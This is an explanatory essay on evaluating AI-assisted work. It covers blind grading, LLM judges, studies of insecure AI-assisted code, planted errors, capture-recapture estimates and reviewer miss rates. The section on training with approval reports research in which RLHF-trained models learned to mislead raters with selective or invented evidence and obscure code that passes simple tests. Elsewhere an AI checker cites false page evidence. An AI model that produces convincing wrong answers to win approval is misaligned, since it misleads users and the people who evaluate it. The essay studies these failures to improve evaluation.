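Graders who do not know which pieces involved AI can still react to the way AI writes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had people write paragraphs about political proposals and then edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. In the main study, about 10,000 readers judged both versions blind. On 0-to-100 scales, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and their writers 7.8 points more confident.

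Some of this may be real improvement, since a model that expands a few notes into a paragraph can add information. But readers also thought the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs were better educated and richer, although both versions came from the same people. A grader who makes similar assumptions about a consultant or a job applicant may well give a higher mark for the same content.

AI also made writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident come across as 18.3 points more confident, compared with 2.6 points for those who had already seemed confident. That leaves graders with fewer hints about where to look for mistakes.

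One remedy is to put all the work into the same form before grading. An assistant can copy each report's recommendation, figures and reasons into a fixed template, and a program can standardise code layout and remove comments. The assistant has to treat both groups' work alike and leave the mistakes in.

Researchers can also ask graders to guess which pieces involved AI. If 100 of 200 pieces did, a grader guessing at random will get between 86 and 114 right about 95% of the time. A much higher score suggests that the blinding failed, but does not prove it. Graders who believe that AI produces bad work will guess "AI" whenever the work is bad, and if AI did make the work worse, they will often be right without having recognised its use. It therefore helps to ask graders why they made each guess.

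### Language models as graders

A language model can grade thousands of pieces cheaply, but Egli and Balebako warn that it may invent flaws or make other errors. It may also favour prose that resembles its own, even if it isn't told which pieces had AI help.

The usual safeguard is to compare the model's grades with human grades on a sample. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a study of how models learn to exploit flawed scoring, includes this check. Its two model judges gave the same yes-or-no label 94% of the time on average, and their combined label matched the human label in 92% of the audited examples.

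A model can agree with people on 92% of grades and still cause a large error in a comparison between groups. Suppose it grades 1,000 pieces, half of them AI-assisted, and disagrees with people on 80. If all 80 are assisted pieces that the model passed and people failed, the pass rate for assisted work is 16 percentage points too high, while the rate for unassisted work is correct. Researchers should report agreement for each group separately, and say whether the model is too lenient or too harsh. Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence than agreement with people, because both models may have the same preference.

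### The Stanford study of insecure code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on unnoticed flaws in AI-assisted work. The experiment used codex-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model that needed extra prompting to answer in the right programming language. The results reveal little about current tools, but later studies still cite them as evidence that AI makes people less careful and more confident.

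The final sample had 33 people with the assistant and 14 without. Two-thirds of the 47 were undergraduates, and only 15% were professionals. Everyone could search the internet and had up to two hours for six short tasks. The researchers dropped one task because its wording was too vague.

| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI | Flaw that stood out among AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
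| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% | Ciphers that are trivial to break |
| Sign a message so that others can verify its sender | 3% | 21% | A weak source of random numbers |
| Open files only if they are in a permitted folder | 12% | 29% | Links inside the folder that lead out of it |
| Add a person to a database | 36% | 50% | Letting an attacker slip commands into the database |
| Turn a number into text with commas | 21% | 14% | Numbers too large for the space set aside for them |

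People with AI help gave fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in the encryption task, where about half of the people with AI help wrote insecure code, compared with 14% of those without it. In the database task, the assistant tended to build the command by joining pieces of text, which works but lets whoever fills in the form add their own commands.

The signing task is weaker evidence of unnoticed harm than it appears in the table. About the same share of each group used a weak source of random numbers (61% with AI and 64% without). The groups differed mainly in the share of answers that graders could not judge (36% with AI and 14% without), for instance because the code did not run. Code that does not run is a real failure, but the person who wrote it would notice at once.

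The overall result is also less certain than its reputation suggests. When Perry and colleagues pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 72% lower to 2% higher (p = 0.056). No single task showed a significant difference in that analysis after correction for testing several tasks. Only 14 people worked without AI, so one person's answer changes that group's percentage on a task by about seven points.

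The grading had weaknesses too. The researchers drew up their categories after reading everyone's solutions, and they do not report keeping the graders from knowing who had used AI. Two raters did agree fairly well on security, with a kappa between 0.68 and 0.88 depending on the task.

On every task, people with AI were on average more convinced that their answer was secure than people without it. This consistency is better evidence than the most striking individual figures, such as those for people whose encryption was insecure. Those with AI rated its security at 3.5 on a five-point scale and those without rated it at 2.0, but only two people without AI had written insecure encryption.

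People tended to write safer code if they specified the task, wrote the outline of a function for the assistant to complete, or asked it for small helper functions, and less safe code if they kept using its last answer as the next prompt. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. People who adjusted how varied the assistant's suggestions were also wrote insecure code less often. On the encryption task, for instance, 20% of them did, compared with 70% of those who left the setting unchanged.

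These are only correlations. People who know more about security probably edit more and explore the settings more, and they would have written safer code anyway. On most tasks, participants with some security background did copy fewer of the assistant's suggestions.

### Studies that found little or no added insecurity

Sandoval and colleagues had reached a different conclusion a year earlier, with an even weaker model. Half of their 58 students got code suggestions, and everyone had two weeks. Three of the researchers then read copies of the students' work that did not show who had received suggestions, which took 66 hours in total.

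The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a treatment's side effects are tolerable. When an ordinary test finds no harm, the study may simply have been too small to detect it. In a non-inferiority test, researchers start by assuming that the harm is larger than a chosen limit, here a 10% higher rate of serious flaws per line of code, and check whether the data rule this out. The data did so for all functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but fell just short for those that also passed the visible tests (p = 0.06).

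The code from students with AI had fewer serious flaws per line but slightly more per function that compiled (2.21 against 2.09), presumably because their functions were longer. Counting flaws per line makes an assistant that writes wordy code look safer. Neither figure suggests a large effect.

The researchers also traced the source of the flaws in the assisted group's code. The students had written 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the model introduced flaws at about the same rate as the students did.

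Asare and colleagues had 25 people, mostly graduate students, solve one problem with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and another without it. Of the 17 who produced working solutions to both, 8 wrote more secure code with Copilot and 9 without it. Their security scores averaged 65.2 out of 100 with Copilot and 66.3 without. Copilot seemed to improve security on the harder problem and make no difference on the easier one.

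Mousavi and colleagues tested 44 professional developers with a newer version of Copilot, running on GPT-4o. Each developer set up an encrypted connection and wrote code that let a program read a user's Gmail account with permission, using Copilot for one of the two tasks. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and they took 23 minutes on average instead of 62. But nobody's code was fully secure on either task, with or without Copilot, even though the developers knew the researchers would check for security.

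Few of the developers noticed the flaws in their code. They said afterwards that their solution was not secure for only 3 of the 44 solutions written with Copilot and 8 of the 44 written without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. In this experiment, the developers overlooked flaws that AI had not caused. A manager who saw only the solutions written with Copilot would find insecure code and unsuspecting developers, and would probably blame Copilot.

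This result is limited because a pass-or-fail grade cannot show that one group did worse when everyone fails. Mousavi and colleagues also counted each type of mistake separately and found only small differences, slightly in Copilot's favour.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may be chance, because all of these studies were small. The Stanford result is compatible with no effect, and the others are compatible with a moderate one. Perry and colleagues got mixed results on their C task, so for C programming their findings hardly conflict with those of Sandoval and colleagues.

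The tasks probably explain some of the rest. Most of the Stanford tasks had an obvious solution that worked but was unsafe, and the safe solution required a fact that the instructions did not mention. When an assistant quickly provides working code, people have less reason to read the documentation, where they might have seen the warning. In the shopping-list program, the danger came from fiddly details of memory management that students got wrong with or without help.

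Studies also differ in which programs they grade. Egli and Balebako recommend checking security only in code that works, since a program that does nothing useful may be safe. But if AI helps weaker programmers finish, the assisted group's working programs will include some from people who would not have finished without it. If those people also know less about security, the tool will look more dangerous than it is. Random assignment does not prevent this selection effect, because the effect arises after assignment. It is safer to also report how many people in each group delivered code that was both working and secure.

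Some frequently cited evidence does not compare people with and without AI. According to Mousavi and colleagues, an early study found security flaws in about 40% of Copilot's suggestions. That result did not show what programmers would have written without Copilot. In a later test on situations where human programmers had introduced a known flaw, Copilot repeated the flaw only about a third of the time.

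### Coding agents

None of these experiments involved coding agents, which plan and change many files at once. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) argues that findings about older tools may not carry over to agents, because checking a large set of changes is different from accepting one line at a time. Controlled comparisons of people with and without agents are hard to find, so it is still unclear whether people produce less secure code with agents than without them.

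Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, come closest. They interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them do security-relevant tasks with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. No one who did the coding tasks asked for security in the first prompt, not even engineers who had just explained the relevant risk in the interview. Years of experience did not reliably predict how well they did. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show that the agent made anything worse. But it suggests that flaws could get through because engineers who used to think about security while writing code now think about it when they review the code, if they have time.

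Asking for security seems to help, but only 4% of users in the Stanford study ever mentioned security in a prompt. Mousavi and colleagues returned to their participants' saved chats and added one request to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption settings but entirely missed several of the flaws in the Gmail task. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that, in 360 controlled runs with agents, small changes to the prompt were the most effective remedy Deng and colleagues tried. A blind comparison of agents should therefore record what each participant asked for. Otherwise, evaluators may mistake a missing instruction for a limit of the tool.

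### A better report with the wrong answer

Good presentation can hide a wrong conclusion in written work, much as a program that runs normally can hide a security flaw. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested this with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, graders rated the work of consultants with AI more than 40% higher than the work of those without it.

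The researchers designed another task to be beyond the model's ability. Consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company, and the spreadsheet was misleading unless they noticed details in the notes. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, but graders rated their written recommendations more highly.

If the researchers had used only a single score for overall quality, AI would have appeared to help on both kinds of task. They found the harm because the task had a right answer and they scored correctness separately. They chose the task so that a 2023 model would fail it, and current models might well solve it, so the 19-point difference doesn't estimate how often AI misleads consultants. Other teams can copy the design by including some tasks with a known answer that their own tool gets wrong.

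High grades for presentation may also reflect the AI's work rather than the person's. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that some of the gains in experiments on simple tasks may come from workers who paste in the AI's output unchanged.

### How training on approval can make errors convincing

Developers train most chatbots partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model to predict these choices, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This works well when people can tell which answer is right, but otherwise it rewards persuasive answers even if they are wrong.

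Suppose raters approve of 80% of right answers, 30% of clumsy wrong ones and 80% of convincing wrong ones. A model that cannot find the right answer can still raise its approval rate by 50 percentage points by learning to give convincing wrong answers instead of clumsy ones, even if nobody intends this.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People had between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models cited selective or invented evidence, and they wrote programs that were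 harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests.

Those models were small and are now old, and people with more time would presumably have caught more of the errors. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how much it affects current chatbots. It is still a reason to worry about blind grading, because graders in a hurry rely on the same signs of quality as the raters whose approval was used to train the model. Giving graders the correct answer, or enough time to work it out, matters more for AI-assisted work than for other work.

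More recent evidence suggests that approval and accuracy can be difficult to combine. In the political-writing study, AI made people's opinions seem more extreme than they were, which most writers said they did not want. They still preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, and warning a new group of writers about such distortions did not change how often they edited or chose the AI version. Röttger and colleagues then built a scoring model to pick out drafts closer to the writer's real position. This reduced the distortion, but writers accepted those drafts less often. A developer who trained a model on acceptance alone would be pushing it toward more distortion. The study concerns distorted opinions rather than wrong answers, but the pressure on the model is of the same kind.

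### Checking confidence against results

Blind grades show how many answers were wrong. To find out whether people could have known which ones, researchers compare the grades with the confidence people stated in each answer. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, each group gives 100 answers and rates each one as 90%, 70% or 50% likely to be right.

| Stated confidence | Unassisted: answers | Unassisted: right | Assisted: answers | Assisted: right |
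|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 27 (90%) | 50 | 38 (76%) |
| 70% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 30 | 23 (77%) |
| 50% | 30 | 15 (50%) | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| All | 100 | 70 | 100 | 76 |

The unassisted group's average confidence is 0.30 × 90 + 0.40 × 70 + 0.30 × 50 = 70%, and 70% of its answers are right. The assisted group's average confidence is 0.50 × 90 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.20 × 50 = 76%, and 76% of its answers are right. Judging by the averages, both groups know how good their work is, and AI has only made it better.

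But people in the assisted group cannot tell their good answers from their bad ones. About three-quarters of their answers are right at every level of stated confidence. They are too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others, and the two errors cancel out in the average. A better summary is the calibration error, which averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each row, weighted by the row's share of answers. It is zero for the unassisted group and 0.50 × 14 + 0.30 × 6.7 + 0.20 × 25, or 14 percentage points, for the assisted group.

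This matters if a team checks only the answers that people feel unsure about. Suppose it checks every answer given with less than 90% confidence and corrects every mistake it finds. The assisted group made fewer errors to begin with, 24 to the unassisted group's 30, but its work goes out with 12 errors and the unassisted work with 3.

Comparing average confidence between groups can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making AI appear to cause overconfidence. The assisted group is six points more confident, but it is also right six points more often. The averages do show overconfidence when confidence rises more than accuracy, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment.

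The calculation requires people to state their confidence as a percentage. Perry et al. and Mousavi et al. instead asked participants how strongly they agreed that their solution was secure, and "agree" does not correspond to any particular chance of being right. The calculation also requires many answers. If 27 out of 30 are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. With 270 out of 300, the range narrows to between 86% and 93%, which is enough to distinguish the two groups in the example.

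## Estimating how many errors reviewers miss

Even careful blind grading counts only the errors that graders find. Suppose graders find 30 errors in assisted work and 30 in unassisted work. If they caught half of the errors in the assisted work and three-quarters of those in the unassisted work, the assisted work contains 60 errors and the unassisted work 40. Graders could plausibly catch a smaller share of the errors in assisted work, because fluent writing can hide mistakes. Researchers therefore need to know the miss rate, the share of real errors that a review fails to find, preferably for each group separately.

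### Planting known errors

One way to estimate the miss rate is to plant known mistakes, or seeded errors, in the work and count how many the reviewers catch. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed this method for testing programs.

If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%. If they also find 30 real errors, and catch real errors at the same rate, the work contains 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 real errors, and the reviewers missed 20 of them.

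Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 12 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 39% to 78%, which puts the total number of real errors between about 38 and 78. The reviewers may therefore have missed between 8 and 48 of them. If they catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the range for the total narrows to between 45 and 57. Both ranges for the total are slightly too narrow, because luck also affects how many real errors the reviewers find.

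To compare assisted with unassisted work, researchers should plant the same kinds of error in both. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before anybody uses the work.

### Comparing what two reviewers find

The other method, capture-recapture, needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. The mathematician George Pólya suggested the same formula for proofreading in 1975, as Klazar (2025) recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. If one reader finds a errors, another finds b, and c errors appear on both lists, the total is approximately

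N ≈ a × b ÷ c

For example, one reviewer finds 16 errors and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The first reviewer found 12 of the second one's 15, or 80%. If she catches 80% of all errors, there are 20 in total. The two lists contain 19 different errors, so both reviewers should have missed only one. For small counts, statisticians often prefer Chapman's version, (a + 1)(b + 1) ÷ (c + 1) − 1, where a and b are the numbers of errors each reviewer found and c is the number they both found. It gives 19.9 here and still produces an estimate when the lists have no errors in common.

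Software engineers have used the method since 1992, when Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews of plans for new software features. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026), nobody knew how many defects those plans contained, so the estimates were hard to check. Briand and colleagues later used requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. The researchers had put back mistakes that people had made or found in earlier work.

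The formula assumes that the reviewers find errors independently, so an error found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some errors are easier than others for every reviewer to find.

Suppose the work in the example also contains 20 errors that neither reviewer can recognise, perhaps because both learned the same wrong rule, bringing the true total to 40. The two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 20. The reviewers expect one remaining error when there are 21, and they cannot tell from their figures that the estimate is wrong. If each reviewer had been equally likely to catch any of the 40 errors, their lists would have had only about 6 errors in common, and the formula would have given 16 × 15 ÷ 6 = 40.

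Tests on software inspections have found this kind of underestimate. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute it to assumptions that software work does not fully meet, and propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Most teams have one or two reviewers per piece of work, so they should treat the estimate as a minimum.

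False alarms can also make the estimate too high. If the second reviewer's list includes five of them, it has 20 entries instead of 15, and the formula gives 16 × 20 ÷ 12, or about 27. Takamatsu and colleagues show the same effect in counts of how often statements in a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis depend on one another. They compared a text search with a complete index. About 82% of the search's matches were correct, and the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.22, which is 1 ÷ 0.82.

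Dividing the work has a similar effect. If one reviewer checks the figures and the other checks the argument, their lists will barely overlap even if they have found nearly everything. Both should read the whole piece, and someone should confirm that each reported error is real before counting it.

### Shared blind spots among AI reviewers

Two AI reviewers cost little, but their errors are often far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models disagreed with that majority on 51 of 1,000 items. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all disagree with it on fewer than one.

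Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of judges:

effective judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence, but item difficulty explained little of the correlation.

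Mixing models from different companies reduces the problem less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt did not eliminate shared errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) ran small tests on five functions, each with one planted bug. AI reviewers caught some bugs every time and others never, depending on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One function used the wrong method of interpolating between rates, and all five reviews of it by one model criticized a sorting assumption but declared the function correct.

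Running the same model twice is even less informative. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review 20 code changes a second time, and it reached the same verdict on every one. When the two lists are identical, a, b and c are equal, so capture-recapture would estimate zero missed errors. Yet at the same effort setting, Opus accepted 25 of the study's 55 wrong changes.

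### When planted errors mislead

Seeding can reveal some blind spots that capture-recapture cannot, but only if the planted errors include the kinds that reviewers tend to overlook. People who plant errors choose mistakes they can think of, which may be easier to find than the mistakes people make without knowing it. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, the 30 real errors they found in the first example imply a total of 100, not the 50 estimated from the 60% rate.

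Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, tested models on both planted and real errors. DeepSeek-R1 caught 94% of the errors planted in English radiology reports but 83% of the errors radiologists had made in Chinese ones. If it found 30 real errors, we would estimate that it had missed about 2 using the 94% rate, but about 6 using the 83% rate. The reports and languages also differed, so planting the errors may explain only part of the gap.

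The mix of errors affects the estimate as much as their origin does. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (2026), Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues planted four kinds of error in radiology reports. In MRI reports, GPT-4.1 caught 80% of the inappropriate recommendations but only 34% of the physically impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. A team that planted only bad recommendations would greatly overestimate how well the model detects other errors.

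Teams can reduce the problem by reusing real errors that got past an earlier review, as in Briand's documents, and by estimating a separate miss rate for each kind of error. But they can only reuse errors that somebody eventually found, so the test still leaves out errors that nobody has ever noticed.

Reviewers, including AI reviewers, may also work differently if they know that someone has planted errors. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested what happens when a prompt reveals how many errors a passage contains. GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for how well its reports matched the actual errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6's matching score rose from 0.28 to 0.51, so a test that revealed the number of errors would exaggerate how well it reviews ordinary work.

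### Why rare errors are easier to miss

A test with many planted errors also changes what reviewers expect to see. Studies have found that people searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

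*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, but they were not significantly worse at telling targets from everything else. The effect was about as large for professionals as for novices. It was stronger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, perhaps because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average probably overstates the effect.

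These experiments mostly involve pictures, and the effect may be weaker or stronger for someone reading code or a contract. If it is similar, a test document full of planted errors will make reviewers look better than they are. By Wolfe's figures, a reviewer who misses 7% of errors in the test could miss 30% at work. Planting errors at their natural rate avoids this problem but requires many documents. If one document in a hundred normally contains a serious error, and the team plants one in every hundred, it needs 2,000 documents to test reviewers on 20 planted errors.

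Planted errors may not keep reviewers alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested adding images known to contain cancer, which did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also led to more false alarms.

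When errors are rarer, fewer can get through even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 3.5 targets per hundred images when half of the images had one, and 0.3 per hundred when only 1% did. An AI tool that makes errors much rarer can therefore still improve the finished work, even if reviewers' miss rate rises.

### Miss rates for AI reviewers

Recent measurements vary so much that a general figure for "AI review" would mean little. Shen and colleagues tested three sizes of Claude 5.5 on 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a manual check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones.

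The models accepted fewer wrong changes at higher effort settings. Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% of them at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. These miss rates apply only to errors that ordinary tests had already failed to catch, and they may be too high. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so some of the acceptances were arguably right.

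If one change in six is wrong, roughly the share among comparable Django changes, a hundred changes include about 17 wrong ones. Opus at medium effort would stop about 9 of them, let 8 through, and reject about 5 good changes. The share of accepted changes that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%. That is useful, but more than a third of the rejections would be false alarms, and developers who keep getting them may stop taking the warnings seriously.

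A false alarm can do more damage when the reviewer also rewrites the work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 contest problems and then review each other's drafts without running them. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing programs and broke 5 of its 83 working ones. GPT-5.5 repaired only 3 of Claude's 10 failing programs and broke 13 of its 106 working ones, so its review made the code worse overall. When Claude reviewed its own drafts, it repaired 3 programs and broke 3. All three arrangements would seem to help if only the repairs were counted.

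AI reviewers have also missed many errors in written analysis. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors, such as a number in the summary that contradicted the results, in 55 computer-science manuscripts. Two older open-weight models found 12% of the errors, and 22% when told to cross-check the text. With the ordinary prompt, they detected none of the reversed trends. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

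A checker can supply false evidence that the work is correct. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate mistakes into a table of facts taken from documents. An AI checker caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped, and cited page numbers as evidence that those cells were correct.

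The results in radiology were much better. Zhou and colleagues gave models and people 100 reports containing 120 known errors, mixed with 100 reports judged free of errors. The two best models did about as well as the radiologists. But the list of known errors came from the hospital's corrections and a further check by annotators who used AI to suggest possible errors. The list leaves out any error that both the corrections and the check missed, so the true miss rates may be higher for both models and people.

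| Study and reviewer | What they reviewed | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues: Claude 5.5 models | AI-written code changes that passed the usual tests | 45–78% | 6–20% of correct changes rejected |
| Xiang and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5's programs | 21% of failing programs not repaired | 6% of working programs broken |
| Xiang and colleagues: GPT-5.5 | Claude's programs | 70% of failing programs not repaired | 12% of working programs broken |
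| Alharbi: two older models | Manuscripts with planted errors | 88%, or 78% when told to cross-check | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues: two best models | Radiology reports with real errors | 17–20% | 3–4% |
| Zhou and colleagues: radiologists | The same reports | 20–22% | 0–1% |

### People and AI reviewers together

People who know the subject can remove many of a machine's errors. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition tools in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are harder to spot than wrong statements, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

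There is less evidence about people reviewing AI-written code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% on complicated passages, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the participants found. Extra reading time is therefore poor evidence that a warning label lowers the miss rate.

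Controlled tests of people and AI reviewers working together on AI-written code are hard to find. How much pairing them could help depends on how often they miss the same errors. If a person and an AI each miss 40% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, the average between Kohli's AI judges, about 25% will get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 40% will.

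In scientific peer review, a person and an AI may find more problems together than two AIs would. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. No human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the problems that the AI reviewers found. However, the AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated person on each paper.

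That advantage could shrink if automation bias leads people to search less carefully once an AI has checked the work. An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning the same drafts to a person alone, an AI alone, or a person who sees the AI's comments, and recording misses and false alarms for each. Teams that use capture-recapture with one human and one AI reviewer should have the person finish listing errors before opening the AI's comments. Otherwise, errors copied from the AI will increase the overlap between the two lists and make the review look more complete than it is.

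## Tracking code after it has been accepted

Some flaws in a program cause no trouble until somebody has to change it. For example, a correct calculation may appear in five places, so that a programmer who later updates only one leaves the other four wrong. Reviewers who look only for errors have no reason to object to such code, because it doesn't contain any yet. Researchers have to track the code after the team accepts it to find out how much harm it does.

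Software is easier to track than most other work because teams usually keep it in a repository, which records every saved change (a commit) with its author and date. Years later, a researcher can look up which lines a commit added, how long they lasted and who replaced them.

### What the delayed measures count

Technical debt refers to shortcomings in code that make later changes slower or riskier. Nobody can measure it directly, so studies rely on several rough signs.

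| Measure | What it counts | What it misses or miscounts |
|---|---|---|
| Code churn | The share of new lines that someone rewrites or removes soon afterwards, commonly within two weeks | Misses bad code that nobody touches; includes quick experiments that ended well |
| Reverts | Accepted changes that someone later undoes completely | Misses faults that programmers repair with a further change |
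| Duplication | Blocks of code that appear more than once | Misses copies with different wording; includes harmless copies |
| Complexity | Branches, loops and nesting that a reader has to keep track of | Includes complexity that the task requires |
| Warnings from automated checks | Patterns that often cause trouble, such as unused variables or ignored errors | Misses wrong logic and poor overall design; includes false alarms |
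| Defects and incidents | Failures in use | Misses failures that nobody reports or can trace to a particular change |

Churn is especially hard to interpret. A programmer who accepts a careless AI draft and repairs it the following week produces churn, but so does one who uses AI to try three designs in a few days and keeps the best. The second programmer's final program may be better than anything she would have had time to write by hand. Asking programmers why they rewrote a sample of lines helps tell the two cases apart. Low churn can also be a bad sign, if people leave the code alone because nobody understands it.

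Some of the counts also rise with the amount of code. A project that doubles in size will probably have about twice as many warnings even if the new code is as good as the old, so a study should report both the total and the number per line.

Every change needs the same follow-up period. Where AI use is rising, assisted changes are newer on average than unassisted ones and have had less time to need repairs. A team that counts all repairs up to today will make AI look safer than it is. It can avoid this by counting only repairs made within, say, 90 days of each change and leaving out changes less than 90 days old.

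### GitClear's figures on churn and copied code

GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing code changes, has published widely cited figures on several of these measures. GitClear (2024) analysed 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported "disconcerting trends for maintainability", including in churn. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covered 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024. According to LeadDev, a website for software managers, those lines came from anonymised private repositories and 25 of the largest open-source projects.

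The 2025 report highlights copying, which leaves several versions of the same code to maintain. Programmers who tidy up a program often move the code instead, to a place where several parts can share it. In 2024, copied lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time in GitClear's data. According to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*, the share of moved lines fell from 25% in 2021 to under 10%, while the share of copied lines rose from 8% to 18%. The list dates the later figures to 2025, although the report's data ended in 2024.

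The size of the increase depends on what counts as duplication. GitClear's headline figure is a fourfold increase in copying, but LeadDev also cites an eightfold increase during 2024 in blocks of five or more lines that repeat nearby code.

These figures show how code changed while AI tools were spreading, which is weak evidence that AI caused the change. The projects in GitClear's data and the people working on them may also have changed during that time, and a trend across all projects has no comparison group. GitClear also has a commercial interest because it sells tools for monitoring such problems.

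*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) analyzed 2,172 developer-weeks of records from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Harding, who runs GitClear, found that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, but also nine times as much churn.

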